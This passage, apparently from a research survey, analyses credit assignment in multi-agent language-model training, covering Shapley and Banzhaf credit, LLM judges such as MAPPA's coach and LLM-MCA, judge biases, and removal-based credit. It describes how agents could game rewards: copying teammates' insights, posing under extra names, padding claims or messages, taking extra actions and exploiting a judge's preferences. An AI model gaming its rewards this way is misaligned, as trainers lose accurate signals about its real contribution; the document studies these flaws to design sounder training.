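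The F1 threshold is very low for a weak team. Untrained teams of four had an F1 of 10.5%, so adding a claim with a 6% chance of being true would have raised their expected score. Under own-success reward, the threshold is half the member's own F1, which is usually even lower because one member finds less than the whole team. The member then adds claims that raise its own score but lower the team's.

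Under the score with a fixed penalty, Shapley credit does not change the threshold for copying, because it divides the gain from a true claim and the loss from a wrong one by the same number of reporters. A member therefore raises its expected credit by repeating any teammate's claim that it considers likely enough to be true.

### What happened in training

He and colleagues recorded how the number of claims per run and their precision changed under five combinations of reward and credit rule.

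| Team score | Credit rule | Training steps compared | Claims per run | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim that includes an altered passage counts | Shapley with citations | 1 and 41 | 2.1 → 17.7 | 33% → 12% |
| Recall | Own success | 1–5 and 27–31 | 0.8 → 36.0 | 34% → 5% |
| Recall | Shapley | 1–3 and 8–10 | 3.0 → 4.1 | 30% → 24% |
| F1 | Shapley with citations | 1–5 and 6–10 | 3.6 → 4.8 | 25% → 20% |
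| Penalty of c = 0.5 for wrong claims | Shapley with citations | 1–5 and 10–12 | 3.1 → 0.8–1.8 | 28% → 42–54% |

Most of these changes fit the thresholds. When wrong claims carried no penalty, members made more claims and a smaller share of them were true. The first row shows that this can happen even with Shapley credit, which changes how a reward is divided but doesn't correct a flaw in the reward itself. The penalty in the last row raised precision, but He and colleagues found that it also suppressed correct findings, since these small models were rarely confident enough to pass the one-third threshold. Own-success training ran for about three times as many steps, so the table can't show how much of the difference between the two recall rows comes from the credit rule.

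The main comparison used F1 for every credit rule and tested the teams on 16 new projects after 40 steps of training in groups of four. All figures are percentages.

| Credit rule | Recall, 4 members | Precision, 4 members | F1, 4 members | F1, 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Team reward | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
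| Shapley credit | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 | 20.1 |

With four members, Shapley credit did best on every measure. Its lead over team reward in recall is small, about six of the 640 planted contradictions in two audits of each project. The main difference is in wrong claims. The percentages imply that teams trained with Shapley credit made about 3 claims per audit, and those trained with team reward about 11. With eight members, Shapley credit improved F1 by only 0.6 points over the untrained team.

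Shapley credit probably raised precision so much because it is less noisy than team reward. It lowers the reward of the member that made a wrong claim instead of lowering everyone's. The thresholds don't explain the increase, because the Shapley value averages over smaller groups, which usually have a lower F1 and therefore a lower threshold, so it should encourage slightly more claims than team reward does.

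The 58.4% precision is also hard to reconcile with the first ten training steps, when precision fell from 25% to 20% under the same score and credit rule. Either precision rose later, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way.

### One agent under several names

Equal splitting gives more credit to an agent that takes part under several names. In the tournament dialogue, three speakers who all hold the insight get 0.2 each, so an agent that controls two of the three names gets 0.4, compared with 0.3 under one name. With k names against one rival, its share is 0.6 × k/(k + 1), which approaches the full 0.6 as k grows.

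Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove a general version of this. In games where players add less to larger groups, a player that copies itself once never lowers its total Shapley value and may raise it. In their example, a player adds 3 if it joins first, 2 on average if it joins second and 1 if it joins last, so its Shapley value is 2. If it enters twice, only the earlier entry adds anything, and that entry tends to come when the player's contribution is still large. Its total rises to 3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/6 = 7/3.

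The Banzhaf value, a related measure, does not reward this form of copying. It averages what a player adds to every possible group of the others, with no extra weight for very small or very large groups. Han and colleagues show that one copy leaves a player's total Banzhaf value unchanged and further copies do not raise it. The table applies both measures to an agent and one rival that hold the same insight.

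| Names the agent uses | Agent's Shapley total | Rival's Shapley value | Agent's Banzhaf total | Rival's Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.075 |

With extra names, the Banzhaf values add up to less than 0.6, which matters little in training. A more serious drawback is that the rival still loses credit when the agent copies itself. In the first row, a single copier also gets as much as the Finder, so the Banzhaf value does not solve the original copying problem.

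An agent can also gain by splitting its work. In the earlier example of a formula and a number that are useful only together, each speaker had a Shapley value of 0.4. If the speaker with the number splits it into two parts and sends them under two names, and the team needs all three messages, each name gets 0.27 and that speaker's total rises to 0.53. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) use an example of this kind to prove that no rule can give every reported name its exact Shapley value and also prevent agents from gaining by adding names.

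In markets for training data, sellers could open extra accounts. One remedy is to group near-duplicates, keep a representative of each group, and calculate credit for groups instead of accounts. In tests on artificial data, duplicating data under extra accounts multiplied a seller's payment by 1.74 under the ordinary Shapley value and by 0.96 with grouping. Grouping cannot detect an agent that splits its work into dissimilar parts.

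In a dialogue, grouping would combine the Finder's and the Repeater's messages and assign 0.6 to the pair. The trainer would still need a rule for dividing that credit, and an equal split would again give each speaker 0.3. Burnat and Davidson also discuss a Shapley variant that accounts for which contributions derive from others. If the trainer counted only the orders in which the Finder joins before the Repeater, the Finder would receive 0.6 and the Repeater nothing. The trainer would need a reliable record of who copied whom to do this. The order of the messages is not enough, because the second speaker may have found the insight independently.

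In most training setups an agent can't add members to the team, because the trainer decides who takes part. But SHARP's planner decides how many workers to call, and in both SHARP and the audit team one model plays every member. All the credit therefore updates the same weights, so the model as a whole gains nothing from extra copies. Copying still changes what training reinforces, though. If one member finds the insight and two others repeat it, exact Shapley credit on the frozen transcript gives each of them 0.2, so copying the insight earns 0.4 in total and finding it earns 0.2.

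## A judge that scores every action

A judge needs only a record of what the agents did, whereas Shapley credit depends on what smaller groups of agents would have achieved. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) uses a judge to train teams of agents that write and run code. Its method, MAPPA (multi-agent training with per-action process rewards from AI feedback), uses the judge's scores as the agents' rewards. The paper calls the judge a coach because it scores every action instead of only the final output. The coach is an outside model that takes no part in the task and doesn't change during training, whereas SEPO's agents rate themselves and each other.

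### What the coach reads

For each action, the coach receives the agent's role and input, what the agent wrote, and the output or error messages from any code it ran. The coach receives the reference answer only for the last agent's last action. It returns a score from 0 (terrible) to 10 (perfect). Li, Ren and Yan found that this scale worked better than decimals between 0 and 1, probably because models' training data contains many ratings out of ten.

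For math problems, the coach is prompted to score how helpful an output is to the whole team, given the agent's role and information. The prompt doesn't include a question about who introduced an idea. In the tournament dialogue, the coach could recognize the Repeater's copy because the Finder's message would be part of the Repeater's input, but the prompt has no instruction to mark copies down. The coach would probably score the Agreer's empty message well below average.

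One published evaluation suggests how a coach can misjudge an agent's work without the reference answer. The agent got stuck counting rectangles in a regular 12-sided polygon, but scored 8 out of 10 for testing and correcting its own ideas. The coach endorsed the agent's early idea that the diagonals of each rectangle must be diameters of the surrounding circle, and criticized it for turning to perpendicular sides instead. The problem is probably the last one on the 2024 AIME II, a US math competition, which counts rectangles whose sides lie along any side or diagonal of the polygon. If so, the coach endorsed a method that misses most of the rectangles and criticized the better one. The rectangles' corners can lie inside the circle, and pairs of diameters give only 15 of the 315 rectangles.

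### From a score to an update

The trainer rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. It then adds up the rewards r from each action onward,

A_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T,

subtracts the average over all agents and actions in the batch, and divides by the standard deviation. Each agent has its own weights and learns only from its own actions.

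Taken literally, this sum rewards agents for taking more actions, because scores are never negative. An agent that finishes in one action with a score of 8 has a total of 0.8. An agent that takes three actions, each scoring 6, has a total of 1.8 at its first action, so training favors the second agent even though each of its actions scored lower. ReMA's division by the number of turns had the opposite effect, favoring short successful dialogues.

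The paper is also unclear about whether the sum includes later agents' scores. In the main text, later rewards reach earlier actions, but the appendix limits this to actions by the same agent. If the appendix is right, the first agent's reward never depends on whether the team got the right answer. On either reading, the expected update raises the coach's total score, which may not raise the team reward, so the signal isn't gradient-correct.

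### Competition math

The math team has three agents. A Problem Solver drafts a solution, a Code Executor checks it with Python, and a Verifier submits the answer. Li, Ren and Yan trained two versions on 512 older AIME problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coach. They tested each version on 30 problems from AIME 2025 and 32 from the easier AMC, with four attempts per problem. In the last two rows of the table, each agent saw only the previous agent's output.

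| Base model | Test | Untrained team | Best checkpoint | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AMC | 60.9% | 78.1% | 22 of 128 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 24.2% | 29.2% | 6 of 120 |
| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 78.1% | 85.9% | 10 of 128 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 49.2% | 66.7% | 21 of 120 |
| Qwen3-4B, limited view | AMC | 72.7% | 76.6% | 5 of 128 |
| Qwen3-4B, limited view | AIME 2025 | 37.5% | 43.3% | 7 of 120 |

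Li, Ren and Yan trained each team once, evaluated it every four steps, and report the best checkpoint's score on each test, which they acknowledge may make the results look better than they are. They give a run length of 106 steps, which means about 26 checkpoints. If all the checkpoints were equally good and each score had a chance error of 3 or 4 points, the best score would still typically be 6 to 8 points above the average. That could explain four of the six gains, but probably not the two of about 17 points.

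Even those two gains don't show that the coach assigned credit well, because Li, Ren and Yan compared the trained teams only with the untrained team and did not train one with shared reward. They limited each agent to 4,000 tokens, including its private reasoning, and instructed the coach to consider this limit. The larger model's messages became shorter during training, so part of its gain may come from finishing within the limit, as with C3 under its 512-token limit.

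The larger model's Code Executor also ran code much more often. This probably helped, but running code can also give the agent another turn, which adds another score to its total.

### Data analysis

The second team works on prediction tasks like those on the competition website Kaggle. A Data Engineer prepares the data, a Modeler trains a predictive model, and an Analyst uses it to submit predictions. All three start from Qwen3-4B. The coach is Gemini 2.5 Pro according to the main text, but Gemini 3 Pro according to the table of settings.

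Li, Ren and Yan trained on 64 tasks and tested on six. In four of the test tasks the team predicts a category (classification), and in the other two it predicts a number (regression). An epoch is one pass through the training tasks.

| Measure | Untrained | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification runs that succeeded | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Regression runs that succeeded | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
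| Regression error, successful runs only | 7.1% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Regression error, each failure counted as 50% | 23.2% | 12.3% | 11.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that the success rate rose by 16.7 points and that quality improved by up to 47%. The 16.7-point rise comes from four more successful runs out of 24, again at the best checkpoint. The 47% is the relative fall from 23.2% to 12.3% in the last row, and almost all of it comes from two more regression runs succeeding. Even if the successful runs had not improved, the figure would have fallen to 12.5%.

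### What ratings save

The clearest advantage of a judge is that it takes less compute. C3's re-runs of the ten-agent chain would take about 760 messages per problem, whereas eight ordinary runs scored by a judge would take 80 messages and 80 ratings. A judge can also score conversations that nobody could replay, because it doesn't require restoring files, websites or a human user's state of mind.

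Ratings still take time and money. Li, Ren and Yan estimate that coaching one math run costs $50 to $150 and that the run takes 8 to 12 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Each coach call took 2 to 5 seconds, and waiting for the coach was the main bottleneck. They estimate 3,000 to 10,000 calls per run, which looks too low, since 106 steps of 32 problems with at least three calls per problem would exceed 10,000.

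A judge also provides a signal when every attempt fails. A team that solves 24% of its problems, as the smaller math team did on AIME 2025, will fail two attempts at the same problem at least 57% of the time. Group-relative training with a shared reward gets no signal from such a pair. The coach can still tell a promising draft from a useless one, or find the error that caused the failure. In one example, a Data Engineer created two new features after setting the list of columns to keep, so its code silently dropped them. The coach found the mistake and scored the action 6 out of 10.

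Li, Ren and Yan say that if a later agent can't find a file, the coach gives the low score to the agent that should have saved it. But their printed scoring guide assigns 2 or 3 to code that "crashed due to upstream failures" and 4 or 5 to code with errors of its own. An Analyst that follows the guide's rules but never receives the test data would therefore score lower than one that makes its own mistakes. The prompt also returns a score only for the agent under review, so the Data Engineer is penalized for the missing file only if the coach detects the problem when scoring the Data Engineer, not the Analyst.

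### A coach that favored regression tasks

Between epochs 11 and 21, classification success fell back to its starting level while regression held steady. Li, Ren and Yan found a possible cause in the coach's scores, which were higher for all three agents on regression tasks. Before training, the gap was 1.15 points for the Data Engineer, 0.51 for the Modeler and 1.80 for the Analyst. By epoch 21, it had grown to 1.67 for the Data Engineer and shrunk to 0.77 for the Analyst. They suggest that the agents learned to exploit this preference, and that the coach could not correct the preference because it scores each action separately and has no information that its scores drive training.

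The scoring guide may have contributed to the gap, because it caps the Analyst's score according to the quality of the predictions. The cap is 3 for a classifier that guesses at random. For a regression model that always predicts the average, the cap is 6 if the true values are evenly spread (a typical error of about 29% of the range) and 8 if they follow a bell curve (about 17%). These caps don't apply to the other two agents, so they can't explain the whole gap. Some of it may also be deserved, because regression runs succeeded more often even before training.

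However, the coach's preference for regression doesn't by itself teach agents to specialize in it, because they can't choose their tasks. An extra point on every regression task is the same whatever the agent writes, so by the baseline argument it cancels from the expected update and only adds noise. To produce specialization, the coach would have to distinguish good work from bad more sharply on regression tasks, or reward habits that help there and hurt elsewhere. The decline in classification is also only two runs out of 16, so there may be little to explain.

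### Scoring steps without knowing which ones mattered

Li, Ren and Yan acknowledge a more basic limitation. The coach criticizes everything an agent could improve, "without knowing which improvements actually matter". A careful check of a step that was already correct can score 9 even if the team would have succeeded without it, while a rough remark that sends the team in the right direction may score 5. An agent could therefore be rewarded for actions that impress the coach but don't help the team.

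They propose a remedy but have not tried it. After the run, the coach would work backward from the outcome, deciding how much of the outcome the last action explains and passing the rest to the action before it. Each action's reward would combine its share of the outcome with its original score.

Working backward could make credit claiming easier. In the tournament dialogue, the coach would first reach the Agreer, whose message doesn't explain the success, and then the Repeater, whose message contains the whole insight. If the coach gives the Repeater all the credit, none is left for the Finder. To avoid this, the coach would have to check where the Repeater got the idea before assigning any credit.

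### Dividing a fixed total

A central judge could instead read the whole run and divide a known team reward among the agents. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, LLM-MCA, this way. A 7-billion-parameter language model reads the agents' observations, actions and team rewards, then gives each agent a score at each step, with an explanation. The agents are small networks that move around grid worlds.

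A fixed total limits general inflation. Suppose each agent's share is

share = team reward × own rating / sum of all ratings,

and the team reward is 1.

| Ratings (Finder, Repeater, Agreer) | Finder's share | Repeater's share | Agreer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9, 4.5, 4.5 (everyone rated half as high again) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6, 6, 3 (only the Repeater impresses the judge more) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

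If all the agents learn to sound more impressive, none of them gains, but if only the Repeater does, it gains 0.15 and its teammates lose 0.15 between them. Under MAPPA's separate scores, the Repeater's reward would also rise, but the coach would not have to lower the Finder's. As with winner-take-all, a fixed total gives each agent some incentive to lower its teammates' rewards. It also gives no feedback after a failure that scores zero, because there is no reward to divide.

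LLM-MCA doesn't reliably keep the total credit fixed. Nagpal and colleagues ask the judge only to "try to make sure" that the credits add up to less than ten. In a foraging-game example from a version that also assigns tasks, the judge gave one agent 15 points and the other 14, after a final team reward of 11. The software then normalizes the credits, but they don't specify how. The explanation in the example is also wrong. It attributes one agent's higher credit to its work in the later stages, but the two agents' credits differ only at the first step.

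The method still did well in games. Over five training runs per setting, it averaged 0.93 on seven foraging tasks, compared with 0.85 for MAPPO, the best of three standard methods. In a simulated warehouse, it averaged 13.3, compared with 1.8 for MAPPO. These games give few rewards, so the gains could come from the intermediate rewards the judge adds for progress toward a goal instead of from how it divides credit. Giving every agent the sum of the judge's rewards would separate the two explanations, but Nagpal and colleagues did not try this.

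*LangMARL* (2026) uses a similar central judge for language agents, but its judge describes each agent's credit in words, and a second component uses that description to revise the agent's policy. Because the credit is text, it has no numerical total to keep fixed.

### How presentation affects judges

A judge can only assign credit well if it responds more to what a message contributes than to how it is written. Most experiments on this compare separate answers to the same question, and length is the easiest feature to measure. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions of them. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judge models favored the longer version by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, all five judges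 chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Longer answers are sometimes better, so it helps to compare judges' preference for length with people's. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of voice models in multi-turn conversations, judge models favored longer responses by 17.3% and people by 12.9%, a difference of only 4.4 points.

These results suggest that padding would raise scores from some judges but not others. Two of the three judges that favor length are listed as Pro and Flash, presumably Google's Gemini models. MAPPA's coaches also came from the Gemini family, yet the larger math team's messages became shorter during training. Telling the coach about the token limit may have been enough to offset the bias.

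Confidence can also mislead a judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o judged claims about Covid and climate, and its accuracy fell sharply when a single adviser argued confidently for the wrong side. The judge was more robust when two advisers debated, although the order of speakers mattered. A judge that scores a speaker whose teammates don't challenge it faces the same risk as with a single adviser.

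Li, Ren and Yan suggest combining several coaches to reduce bias. This would help with errors that differ between models, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that it does not remove the biases the models share.

There is less evidence from teams. Jiang and colleagues describe a medical case in which the grading criterion required clear opposition to an option, and all three agents failed to state it. One of them had written that the option might be considered "only as a last resort". Because of this phrase, their attribution method put most of the penalty on that agent, with a total error of 12 points. Assigning a 9-point penalty entirely to one agent, instead of splitting it equally among the three, would produce an error of that size.

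Judges can also confuse reporting a claim with making it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) reexamined a travel-booking team whose agents were told to flag conflicts between their records. The original judge counted an agent as wrong when it only reported a teammate's error. When three judge models voted on what each agent had asserted, they found no case in which a teammate exposed to the wrong destination had asserted it. A judge that makes this mistake with errors might also credit an agent for an insight it only quoted.

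A judge's instructions may not mention who made an argument first. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) has a judge rate each debater from 0 to 5 on eight qualities, including clarity, specificity and evidence. None of the eight covers originality, so a copy rated one point higher than the original on both clarity and specificity, with the other ratings equal, would score two points higher in total.

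None of these experiments directly tests credit claiming. A direct test could keep the ideas and their order fixed and change only how the Repeater introduces the insight, from "as the Finder said" to "my idea is". If this raised the Repeater's score or lowered the Finder's, the judge would be rewarding the claim itself.

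## Whether ratings match the measured effect of a message

A trainer can check a judge by removing an agent or a message, rerunning the rest of the team, and comparing the change in the score with the judge's prediction. Two groups did this in 2026 on teams they were not training. Lu and colleagues removed whole agents, and Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Wrong but Useful*, removed single messages.

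### Predicting a removal instead of running it

The judges in Lu and colleagues' study had a narrower task than MAPPA's coach. They predicted whether a team would still succeed without certain agents. The idea comes from *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to credit each agent in a debate by the effect of its removal, without running a second debate. After a debate ended, the researchers told the remaining agents to rethink the question while disregarding one named agent, and treated the new answers as the result of removing that agent.

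With GPT-3.5 as the stronger agents, telling agents to disregard a colleague moved the team's accuracy in the same direction as removing that colleague in 14 of 18 comparisons. But in one set of math debates, a full team of two strong agents and a weak one scored 76.1%. Removing a strong agent gave 75.7% and removing the weak one gave 81.5%, whereas telling the others to disregard either one gave 81.1%. An agent that has already read a colleague's argument may not be able to set it aside.

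Lu and colleagues tested the idea with newer models on four kinds of task: crafting items in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research questions about a fixed set of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and competitive programming (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five workers. Workers in independent teams never communicated, while those in decentralized teams shared their findings after each round. In centralized teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and wrote the answer. Hybrid teams also had an orchestrator, but their workers could message each other directly.

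The experiment ran every possible group of agents three times on each of 100 tasks. The judge read the task and the transcripts of all the agents, each labeled as active or removed. It had to disregard the removed agents and return 1 if the others would have succeeded alone and 0 if not. The judge's prompt contained no reference answer.

The table gives the rank correlation between the groups' predicted and real success rates. The judge is GPT-5-mini, which Lu and colleagues considered the strongest of the four they tried.

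| Task | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.74 | −0.08 |
| WorkBench | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | −0.74 | 0.76 | 0.36 | −0.27 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

On PlanCraft, separate rounds of real removals agreed with each other at only 0.76 to 0.86, so a judge could hardly match the removals more closely than that. By this standard, the judge often ranked the groups reasonably, though it failed badly in a few settings.

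The judge's predicted success rates were much less accurate than its ordering. In 11 of the 16 settings, guessing the average every time would have been closer to the real rates. The judge usually overestimated success. On PlanCraft, its predictions for individual tasks were wrong 30 to 52% of the time, mostly because it expected success from groups that failed. The more capable GPT-5.4 overestimated even more.

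On LiveCodeBench, judges overestimated some groups' success rates more than others, so the error does not cancel out of removal credit. Only one agent, the Coder, can edit the program, so every group without it fails. Judges predicted success rates of 0.10 or less for those groups when the agents worked independently, but substantially higher rates when the agents communicated, which shrinks the Coder's credit.

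A likely reason is that the judge reads a frozen transcript, where the remaining messages can repeat what the removed agent contributed. This can't explain the judges' overestimates for the independent BrowseComp-Plus teams, which succeeded on 4% of questions while judges predicted rates of 20% to 50%. Those judges probably mistook wrong answers for right ones.

Lu and colleagues tried a detailed rubric, self-critique and a vote over three judgments. On hybrid PlanCraft teams, each raised the rank correlation from −0.08 to about 0.64 but made the overestimates larger. They conclude that better prompting does not replace running the team. A trainer who only needs to know which agents mattered more might still use the improved ordering.

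Predictions are tempting because they cost less than real runs. Evaluating every group on PlanCraft cost about $7 per team structure with judges and $264 with real runs. *Agent That Matters*, an earlier version of the study that used software-writing teams, also found that predicted removals did not faithfully reproduce real ones, but reported that the predicted removals increased token use.

A judge's accuracy may depend on what it has to work out. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites a benchmark on which judges found the step responsible for a team's failure only about 14% of the time. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues had a model trace which statements supported the answer, and the resulting credits had a rank correlation of 0.814 with Shapley values from real runs. This method also needed 85.7% fewer model calls. But their three agents worked separately, so the model didn't have to account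 for agents copying one another.

### When removing one agent is enough

Lu and colleagues also compared removal credit with the Shapley value, using real deletions for both. The two measures ranked agents similarly, with an average correlation of 0.82. Agreement was highest in teams with one indispensable member, such as the orchestrator or the Coder.

On WorkBench, two agents had identical roles. Removing either one changed little, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.50 in independent teams and 0.10 in decentralized ones. Duplicates caused the same disagreement in the hand-worked examples.

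Lu and colleagues tested whether the choice mattered in practice by using each ranking to decide which agents to remove, replace or give better prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, average success was only 0.004 lower with removal credit than with the Shapley value, and computing removal credit took between one-twelfth and one-half as many tokens. This supports using removal credit to find which agent to change. The result is less informative about training, where a signal can undervalue duplicates and still give a correct gradient.

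### A wrong answer that contained a useful formula

Yang and colleagues studied a simpler team. Five agents receive the same problem. Each has a role, such as checking units or estimating a range, and writes one message without seeing the others' work. The message gives a proposed answer, then the key idea, the main assumption and something to check. An integrator then reads the problem and all five messages and writes the final answer. It is warned that the proposed answers may be wrong.

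A message's value is its removal credit, the change in the integrator's success rate when the message is removed. Because senders don't read each other's messages, no sender can copy another's message, and deleting one from a frozen transcript gives the same result as re-running without it.

One problem asks how much a 250 mm metal slab can be thinned in one pass between rolls 450 mm in diameter, with a 10° angle of bite. The accepted answers run from 6.60 to 7.40 mm. All five messages proposed wrong answers. One proposed 1.73 mm, but also stated that the maximum reduction is

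R × tan²(angle of bite),

where R is the radius of the rolls. With R = 225 mm, this gives 7.00 mm. Another message proposed 39.67 mm. The table shows how the integrator did in new runs.

| Messages the integrator read | Right answers | Credit of the missing message |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 13 of 40 | |
| All except the one with the formula | 0 of 20 | 0.325 − 0 = +0.325 |
| All except the one proposing 39.67 | 19 of 20 | 0.325 − 0.95 = −0.625 |

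An answer checker would give both messages zero, although one raised the success rate by 32.5 points and the other lowered it by 62.5. The formula's credit also depends on which other messages are present. Without the 39.67 message, the integrator nearly always succeeded, so the formula's credit in that smaller set could have been as high as 0.95.

Yang and colleagues searched their results for a case with one very helpful and one very harmful message, and only this one met their conditions. The test removed whole messages, so it can't prove that the formula was the part that helped. It does show that a wrong message can be useful. It is harder to establish whether this happens regularly, because a single change in the final answer may be luck.

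### Why identical inputs come first

The integrator did not always repeat itself exactly, even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token and should therefore do so. Yang and colleagues gave it the same five messages twice in each round of tests. The two answers differed in correctness in 2.1% of rounds with Google's open model Gemma and in 7.3% with OpenAI's gpt-oss.

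They tested 1,000 problems and 5,000 messages with each model. If a trainer had removed each message once and none of them had any effect, about 105 of Gemma's outcomes and 365 of gpt-oss's would still have changed at these rates. Counting how many changes favored the message would not have identified the useful messages either. With Gemma, 55.0% of the changes favored the message, compared with the 56.9% expected from identical inputs.

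The recorded outcome of the original run is a poor comparison for another reason, which *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) illustrates with a small artificial system. In slightly simplified form, a run consists of a useless coin flip, a decisive coin flip, and a final step that copies the decisive flip 90% of the time. The score is the average of the decisive flip and the final step. In the recorded run both were 1, so the score was 1.

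Now the trainer goes back to the useless flip, redraws it and lets the run continue. This also redraws the decisive flip, so the score averages 0.5 and the useless flip appears to be worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Redrawing the decisive flip also gives an average of 0.5, so the two flips look equally important.

The error disappears if the trainer also re-runs the system with the step unchanged:

- useless flip: 0.5 if kept, 0.5 if redrawn, so its credit is 0
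- decisive flip: (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 if kept, 0.5 if redrawn, so its credit is 0.45.

Mahale instead reuses the original run's random numbers. This gives the useless flip exactly zero, but it does the same to the decisive flip in about one run in ten. In those runs the final step does the opposite of the decisive flip, so their effects on the score cancel.

### Whether the effects repeated

Yang and colleagues tested every message in five rounds. With Gemma, 73 messages that gave wrong answers seemed to help consistently. Some of the best results among thousands of noisy measurements are bound to be due to chance, so they ran 20 new rounds for each of the 73.

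In the new rounds, 34 of the 73 wrong messages passed a statistical test. Running the same test on wrong messages that had originally shown no effect gave an estimate of how many would pass by chance. The upper bound on that number ranged from 11.4 to 20.8, depending on how these controls were scored. The count of 34 is well above that range, so some wrong messages do help. But the average effect in the new rounds was only 35% of the original estimate, so most of the apparent benefit was due to luck.

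A message might also help just by giving the integrator more text. In a separate experiment with Gemma, Yang and colleagues replaced messages with neutral text of the same word count in the same position. Wrong messages that had originally helped raised success by 25.5 points over an empty position and by 20.0 points over neutral text (95% interval 7.6 to 32.2), so most of the benefit came from their content. The other 5.5 points could be chance or an effect of the extra text. If the extra text did help, removal credit would reward an agent for padding.

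Of the 2,451 wrong messages in that experiment, 2,135 had shown no measurable effect in the original rounds, 165 had helped and 151 had hurt.

The evidence from gpt-oss is much weaker. Yang and colleagues selected wrong messages that had helped in the first two rounds and measured their effect again in the other three. Gemma's messages still raised success by 37.4 points, but those from gpt-oss, the noisier model, had an effect of 0.0 points, so all of their apparent benefit had been due to chance.

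Gemma's result also depends on one benchmark. Without SciBench, a set of college science problems, 19 messages pass the new test, fewer than the 22.7 that might pass by chance under the strictest scoring of the controls. The format of the messages may matter too, because the agents had to state an answer before reasoning. When Yang and colleagues asked for the reasoning first, the share of wrong answers on problems that Gemma could solve alone fell from 52.0% to 32.5%. They did not measure whether the remaining errors were useful.

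### How much correctness leaves out

To find out what a rating based on correctness would miss, Yang and colleagues compared two methods of choosing which of five messages to remove, if any. The first used each message's measured effect in four rounds. The second was given the correctness of each message's answer and used the same four rounds to decide whether to remove a right one, a wrong one or none, then picked at random within that category. With Gemma, the integrator's accuracy on the fifth round was 1.61 points higher under the first method (95% interval 1.01 to 2.25).

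The two methods did equally well on 256 of the 262 sets that contained both right and wrong answers, so knowing which answers were right was nearly enough in those sets. About 89% of the difference between the methods came from the 367 sets in which every answer was wrong.

A correctness rating fails as a training reward on those sets. A judge that rates correctness gives all five messages about the rolling problem the same low score. Subtracting the average then makes every advantage zero, so training neither encourages the formula nor discourages the 39.67. If another message had proposed 7.00 mm with no useful reasoning, the judge would have rated it above the formula, which would then get too little credit even though it helps the team.

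A judge that reads the reasoning could in principle do better. Yang and colleagues gave an untuned judge the same input as the integrator and asked it to predict which message's removal would do the least harm. The table compares the judge with other methods of choosing, across both models, when each method had to remove exactly one message.

| How the message was chosen | Gain over random removal (points) |
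|---|---|
| Measured effects in four rounds | 2.56 |
| Known correctness of each answer | 0.93 |
| Small model trained on features of the messages | 0.15 |
| Message length | 0.11 |
| Sender's stated confidence | 0.06 |
| Judge | 0.04 |

The judge did no better than chance, and the 95% interval for its gain had an upper limit of only 0.52 points. The sender's confidence and the length of its message were equally uninformative, so a judge swayed by either would reward something unrelated to the message's effect. The comparison is not quite fair, because measuring effects requires many extra runs and the reference answer. Yang and colleagues didn't test judges trained to rate reasoning, which might do better.

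In 278 of Gemma's 367 all-wrong sets, removing one message rather than another made no difference, because the integrator either always failed or always succeeded. Gemma's full team was also no more accurate than a single model.

### What one noisy removal pays

Measured credit has the opposite weakness. Suppose a trainer runs the rolling problem once with all five messages and once without a given message, and uses the difference between the two results as that message's credit. The success rates above give the following probabilities. The middle row is a hypothetical message whose removal leaves the success rate at 0.325.

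| Message | Credit of +1 | Credit of 0 | Credit of −1 | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the formula | 32.5% | 67.5% | 0% | +0.325 |
| Has no effect | 21.9% | 56.1% | 21.9% | 0 |
| Proposes 39.67 | 1.6% | 34.3% | 64.1% | −0.625 |

The useless message receives full credit about two-thirds as often as the formula does. With 20 runs on each side, the standard error of its credit falls from 0.66 to 0.15, which is small enough to distinguish the useless message from the formula in most cases.

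Over many updates, the useless message's chance credits and penalties cancel, so this noise slows training without misdirecting it. They don't cancel if the trainer discards negative credits, as SHARP's planner bonus does. The useless message would then earn 0.22 on average, compared with 0.325 for the formula, and an agent could collect that reward by adding messages to problems whose outcome is uncertain.

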